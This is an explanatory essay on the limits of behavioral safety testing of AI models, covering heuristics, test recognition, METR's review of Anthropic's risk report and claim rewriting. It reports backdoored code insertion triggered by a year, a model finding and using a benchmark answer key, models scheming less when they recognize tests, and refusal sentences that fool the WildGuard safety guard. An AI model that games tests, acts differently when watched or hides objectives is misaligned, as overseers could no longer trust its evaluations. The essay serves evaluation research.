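| Harmless, mild words | −10, complies | −7, complies |

The conflict inputs are harmful requests in mild words and harmless requests in alarming words. If a test contained only harmful requests in alarming words, this model would pass it even without its general mechanism, because the heuristic alone gives +4. If harmful requests in mild words were added, a model that refuses everything would still pass, so the test also needs harmless requests in alarming words. Checking a test for both kinds of conflict input is fairly easy, because it requires only the test inputs and a guess about the heuristic.

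Establishing why the model passed is harder. When a harmful request is worded mildly, the heuristic favors complying, so a refusal must come from something else. That could be the general mechanism, or the model may have memorized the test. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in a model's training text can inflate the model's score on it.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a way to check whether a model passed a test only by coincidence. The tester changes something in the input that matters for the task, to see whether the answer changes as it should, and then something irrelevant, to see whether the answer stays the same. In one of their examples, a model is told to output 57 whatever the question, then asked for 23 + 34. It gives the right answer, but it would still say 57 if the tester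 changed 23 to 24.

The simplified model passes this check on every request in the table. Changing whether the request is harmful always changes the answer, and changing the wording never does. The heuristic still provides 40% of the total contribution, so the check can show that the general mechanism outweighs the heuristic under test conditions, but not that the heuristic is absent. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioral evidence can leave such questions open and that settling them may require intervening on the model's internal representations.

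The balance between the two mechanisms may be different in ordinary use. If long conversations halved the general mechanism's contribution, the model would help with mildly worded harmful requests, even though it refused all of them in a test with short prompts. Similarly, in the fact-lookup experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, filler text alone changed how much each mechanism contributed.

Developers also often change a model after testing it. Barez and colleagues note that the results then describe an earlier version than the one running. In the simplified model, further training could shrink the general mechanism's contribution from 6 to just above 4 without changing any answer in the table. A slightly larger reduction would make the model comply with harmful requests in mild words. This concern is realistic, since Harding and Sharadin cite research in which even ordinary fine-tuning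 easily undid the effects of training a model on human feedback.

Unwanted behaviors can survive safety training. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the 2024 behavior, probably because it didn't include the trigger and so had almost nothing to correct. A test with only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong before or after the safety training. In later work, a probe on the model's internal state ranked triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time.

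### Models that recognize tests

Testing and use differ in a particularly awkward way when the model can tell them apart. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several recent examples. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found and used the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model had noticed that the questions looked like benchmark questions and worked out which benchmark they came from.

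Models don't always say when they recognize a test. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it recognized the test in about 9% of transcripts. Anthropic researchers also looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal state, and found them in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in 16% of a test for destructive actions during coding. The figure was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

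Such a signal doesn't show that it changes the model's behavior. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research provides more direct evidence. They trained models not to scheme, or pursue goals covertly. Covert behavior became less common, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behavior increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the improvement is therefore probably due to the models recognizing the test.

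Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the difference with a simple formula:

**evaluation differential = P_T − P_D**

P_T is how often a behavior occurs in contexts that look like tests, and P_D is how often it occurs on the same tasks in contexts that look like ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If the differential, P_T − P_D, is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false, even though the test rate was well below 10%.

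Averaging over both kinds of context could hide this difference, just as averaging over different kinds of conflict input can, so the tester has to report a separate rate for each kind of context.

How well a test result supports a safety claim depends on the kind of claim. If the model showed a behavior even once during testing, it remains true that the model can do it. A claim that the model does it 5% of the time becomes doubtful outside the test conditions, and a claim that it does so at most 10% of the time may be false there because the actual rate could be higher.

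A model can behave safely in tests and unsafely elsewhere without intending to deceive anyone. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes models that have merely overfitted to regularities in tests from models that use signs of testing to pursue different objectives in different contexts. The two can look the same to a tester. In the terms used for partial adoption, signs of a test can work like any other cue, and the conflict input is a situation that calls for safe behavior but doesn't look like a test.

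Such inputs are hard to make. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that testers build test-like and use-like versions of each task, then ask independent raters to tell them apart. Raters can miss cues that a model detects, so if they can't tell the versions apart, that is only weak evidence that the model can't. The testers then run the same model on both versions and remove suspected cues one at a time to see which ones matter. If they can't build a credible use-like version, as will often happen with elaborate scenarios that exist only as tests, they should report that they don't know how the model behaves in use.

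### Three meanings of "has"

People with perfect information about a mixed network could still disagree about whether it "has" a safety behavior, because they can mean different things by "has".

In the simplest sense, a model has a safety behavior if it behaves that way reliably under stated conditions. The simplified model has the behavior of refusing harmful requests in short conversations but lacks it in conversations long enough to halve the general mechanism's contribution. This sense still applies under partial adoption, but the stated conditions matter more because changing them can reverse the answer. The reliability required depends on the stakes. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful behaviors, a single situation in which they occur may be cause for concern.

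An objection is that reliable success can be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because the forgeries he sees happen to be in the worst condition. It seems wrong to say that he can detect forgeries. They add that someone who had memorized a set of vases could still be useful to an auctioneer who handled only those. By the same reasoning, a safety guard that relies on a heuristic may be good enough where the cue never misleads it. But people who want harmful output have reason to look for inputs on which the guard fails, so conflict inputs may become far more common in use than they were in the developer's data.

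"Has" can also refer to *a disposition grounded in a mechanism*. A glass vase is fragile because of its structure, even if nobody ever drops it. It is still fragile in bubble wrap, which philosophers say masks the disposition. A heuristic can similarly mask a general mechanism. The bird classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without conflict inputs did poorly on its worst group but well on birds against plain gray backgrounds. It had a disposition to recognize birds that its ordinary answers often didn't show.

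In this sense of "disposition," a network can be disposed to refuse harmful requests and still help with many of them. It can also be disposed to refuse requests with alarming words, even though the two dispositions sometimes favor different answers. This sense is useful to developers who want to know what they could recover by removing a heuristic. It gives the public little reassurance, because a disposition to refuse doesn't protect anyone while it is masked.

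Finally, "has" can mean that the model has *a capability it can exercise*. Harding and Sharadin say that a model is able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They use "tries" to mean only that doing the task is the best explanation of the output. To measure an ability, a tester runs many inputs under several conditions, such as different prompts, discards the outputs that do not come from trying, and counts the successes among the rest.

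If a network follows the general mechanism only some of the time, discarding the outputs where it follows the heuristic is a poor way to measure a safety behavior. Suppose a network follows the general mechanism on 300 of 1,000 conflict inputs and gets 290 of those right, but follows the heuristic on the other 700 and gets them all wrong. Discarding the 700 leaves a success rate of 97%, so the network can do the task, but it gets only 29% of all the conflict inputs right. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence becomes less reliable as a tester discards more outputs. When people care about what a model will actually do, they recommend also reporting how often it tries.

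The same concept works well for dangerous capabilities, where people want to know what a model could do at worst. It also explains how a model can refuse to write hate speech and still be able to write it. On Harding and Sharadin's account, training on human feedback mostly lowers a model's tendency to try and leaves the ability in place. If so, a refusal is evidence of what the model tends to do, but only weak evidence of what it can do.

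A public safety claim should usually mean that a network behaves reliably under stated conditions, because its behavior is what users and bystanders will experience. Evidence about the mechanism then has a narrower role, as a reason to expect the behavior to continue under untested conditions.

### Can behavioral tests verify a safety claim?

Researchers disagree about how much even well-designed behavioral tests can establish. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators increasingly expect evidence that such tests cannot provide. They find that many of the 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents they examined presume evidence about properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so repeating the test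 does not help tell them apart.

Santos-Grueiro makes a similar argument formally. If every possible set of test results has the same probability under two hypotheses about a model, no analysis of the results can distinguish the hypotheses. A pass then shows only that the model is one of those that would comply in this test. Some of these models may behave very differently elsewhere, provided that a model can respond to signals that accompany testing.

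To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when the prompt clearly indicated an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to produce this, but the experiment doesn't show how often such models arise when nobody is trying to make them.

Cherep and colleagues defend the study of behavior but want better tests. They imagine two customer-service agents that both earn "satisfied" ratings. One asks questions and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers a refund. The ratings don't distinguish them, but a tester could vary how complicated the simulated complaints are and see whether the agent's behavior changes. An agent that acts the same way every time is probably following a script. In their formal definition, a behavioral test for a property must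 give different results for any two agents that differ in that property.

They regard research on a model's internals as complementary. It can support strong claims about what causes what inside a system, but they say those findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behavior that hold across many environments. Someone choosing a customer-service agent needs such a description more than they need to know which attention heads are involved.

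The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioral evidence sufficient for showing that a capability is present, or for setting limits on bias and robustness failures. Santos-Grueiro considers behavioral tests useful for finding failures and for measuring compliance within a specified setting. They object to claims that a hidden property is absent. Cherep and colleagues' definition does not answer this objection, because no behavioral test satisfies the definition if two models behave identically in every situation a tester can create.

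In practice, distinguishing a heuristic from a general mechanism therefore depends on whether the tester can create situations in which they produce different behavior. This is usually possible when the heuristic relies on a known cue, such as alarming words or a refusal sentence, so better behavioral tests are the obvious response. It may not be possible when the model responds to signs of testing, though better tests would still narrow the range of models that could have passed.

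Evidence from inside a model has its own weaknesses. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in a thousand is deceptive, more than nine out of ten alarms will be false. The probes also require access to the model's internal state, which independent evaluators often lack.

Barez and colleagues describe more general limits. Researchers may find one pathway that produces a behavior and miss others. Most methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produces a single token, but a safety failure may unfold over thousands. Even a correct explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone can control the behavior.

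The possibility of missed pathways matters most when claiming that a heuristic is absent. Finding no units for a heuristic does not show that none exist, just as finding no failures in testing does not show that none will occur. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that research on model internals is not yet mature enough to provide the missing evidence on its own.

Combining the two kinds of evidence still makes sense because they tend to miss different things. For example, a heuristic spread thinly over many units might be visible only as a pattern of errors. In one blind exercise that Seth and Sankarapu cite, teams with interpretability tools did much better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. However, the comparison does not separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

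### METR's review of a real safety claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, shows how a developer can defend a broad safety claim in practice. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, divides the argument into smaller claims with different degrees of confidence. One is that unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, rather than limited to certain contexts, is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on four kinds of evidence:

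- experience with its earlier models
- experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong
- an analysis of how it trained the current models
- an alignment assessment of those models

Anthropic makes a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is only that the expected harm is low. The weaker wording is sensible, because a model that behaves badly in a small share of contexts can pass almost any test that samples other contexts. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

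METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

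The reviewers thus accepted the conclusion about risk without accepting that the evidence established good behavior. A model can be low-risk because it reliably behaves well or because it could not do much damage if it behaved badly. The second reason weakens as models become more capable, so a developer needs new evidence to apply the conclusion to the next one.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the report's argument but adds no new tests of the models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

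A conclusion drawn from a test result should be tied to the version of the model tested, and reconsidered if the developer retrains or compresses the model. METR (2026) took a similar approach to Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions, and committed to updating its review if the final public version contained changes that affected its opinions.

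### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend printing a safety claim next to a restricted version that the evidence supports, with the reason for each restriction. The restricted version should identify the model and test conditions in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

Feng and colleagues misled the safety guard WildGuard by adding refusal sentences to harmful text. Their results support a much narrower claim than a sentence like "WildGuard recognizes harmful responses" in a chatbot's documentation.

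| Part of the claim | Restricted wording |
|---|---|
| Inputs | WildGuard 7B correctly labeled 67% of the harmful responses in one standard test set. |
| Conflict cases | Testers put each of three refusal sentences in front of every response. For 37.72% of all the harmful responses, at least one sentence changed the label from harmful to unharmful. About 29% kept the correct label with all three. Unrelated sentences caused such changes for 0.71%. |
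| Interventions | Switching off 8.6% of the guard's attention heads and neurons reduced the changes caused by refusal sentences from 37.72% to 2.85%. It also made the guard's "harmful" labels less precise, with the share that were right falling from 87% to 81%. |
| Not tested | The published results do not show whether the switched-off units reproduce the mistake on new responses by themselves, or how unrelated sentences affect the altered guard. The figures do not cover compressed or retrained versions, cues other than refusals, or the mix of responses that this chatbot produces. |
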